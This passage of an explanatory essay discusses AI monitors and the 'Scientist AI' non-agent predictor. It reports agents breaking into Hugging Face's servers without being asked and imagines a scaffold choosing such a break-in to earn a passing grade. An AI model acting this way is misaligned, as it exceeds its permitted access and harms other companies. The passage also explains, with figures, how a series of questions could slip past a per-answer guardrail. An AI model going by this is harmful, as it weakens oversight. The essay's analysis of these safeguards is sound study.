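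OpenAI has since built a monitor for its long-running model that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. But OpenAI had designed them in response to failures like these, so the replays provide little evidence of how they would handle a new kind of failure.

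### Is a model safe because it is not an agent?

A model that isn't an agent might avoid these problems. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with no stake in what happens can forecast other people's plans and deceptions without having any of its own. If their argument works, the model won't steer the world towards its own goals, but a system built with it still might. Their guarantees don't cover agentic systems that use the predictor, or deliberate misuse.

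The obvious risk is that someone deliberately misuses the predictor. In the message example, changing one word of the code meant the same predictor was used to avoid getting an answer. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that accidents are a problem too, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Suppose a developer had put an honest predictor into a scaffold that considers many actions and picks the one most likely to earn a passing grade. If breaking into another company's servers had the best odds, the scaffold would pick that. This would happen even though the predictor had no goal and its forecasts were true, because the developer had written the wrong score.

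The design would still have advantages here. A reviewer could read the scoring rule before the run. The scaffold could also use the predictor to estimate how likely an action was to harm anyone, but only if somebody wrote the code for that check.

Scientist AI's guardrail does ask, but whether it can stop a user with a loop depends on who controls it. A user with a copy of the predictor can leave the guardrail out. If the developer keeps the predictor and screens every answer, the user can still ask a long series of questions. Suppose that the guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of harm by up to 10%, that they start at 1 to 10,000, and that each of 100 answers uses the full allowance (all figures invented). The odds of harm are then

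$$\frac{1.1^{100}}{10{,}000} \approx 1.4,$$

which is a probability of about 58%. The safety proof assumes that this doesn't happen. A limit on the total increase across a series of questions would help, but only if the developer could tell which questions belonged together.

A model without goals of its own would still be worth having, because a predictor that only answers questions would not by itself start an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which no human asked the agents to carry out. But if other people can run the model in a loop, they supply the goals, so the developer has to control who can run it this way, with which tools and for how long, much as with a model trained to be an agent.
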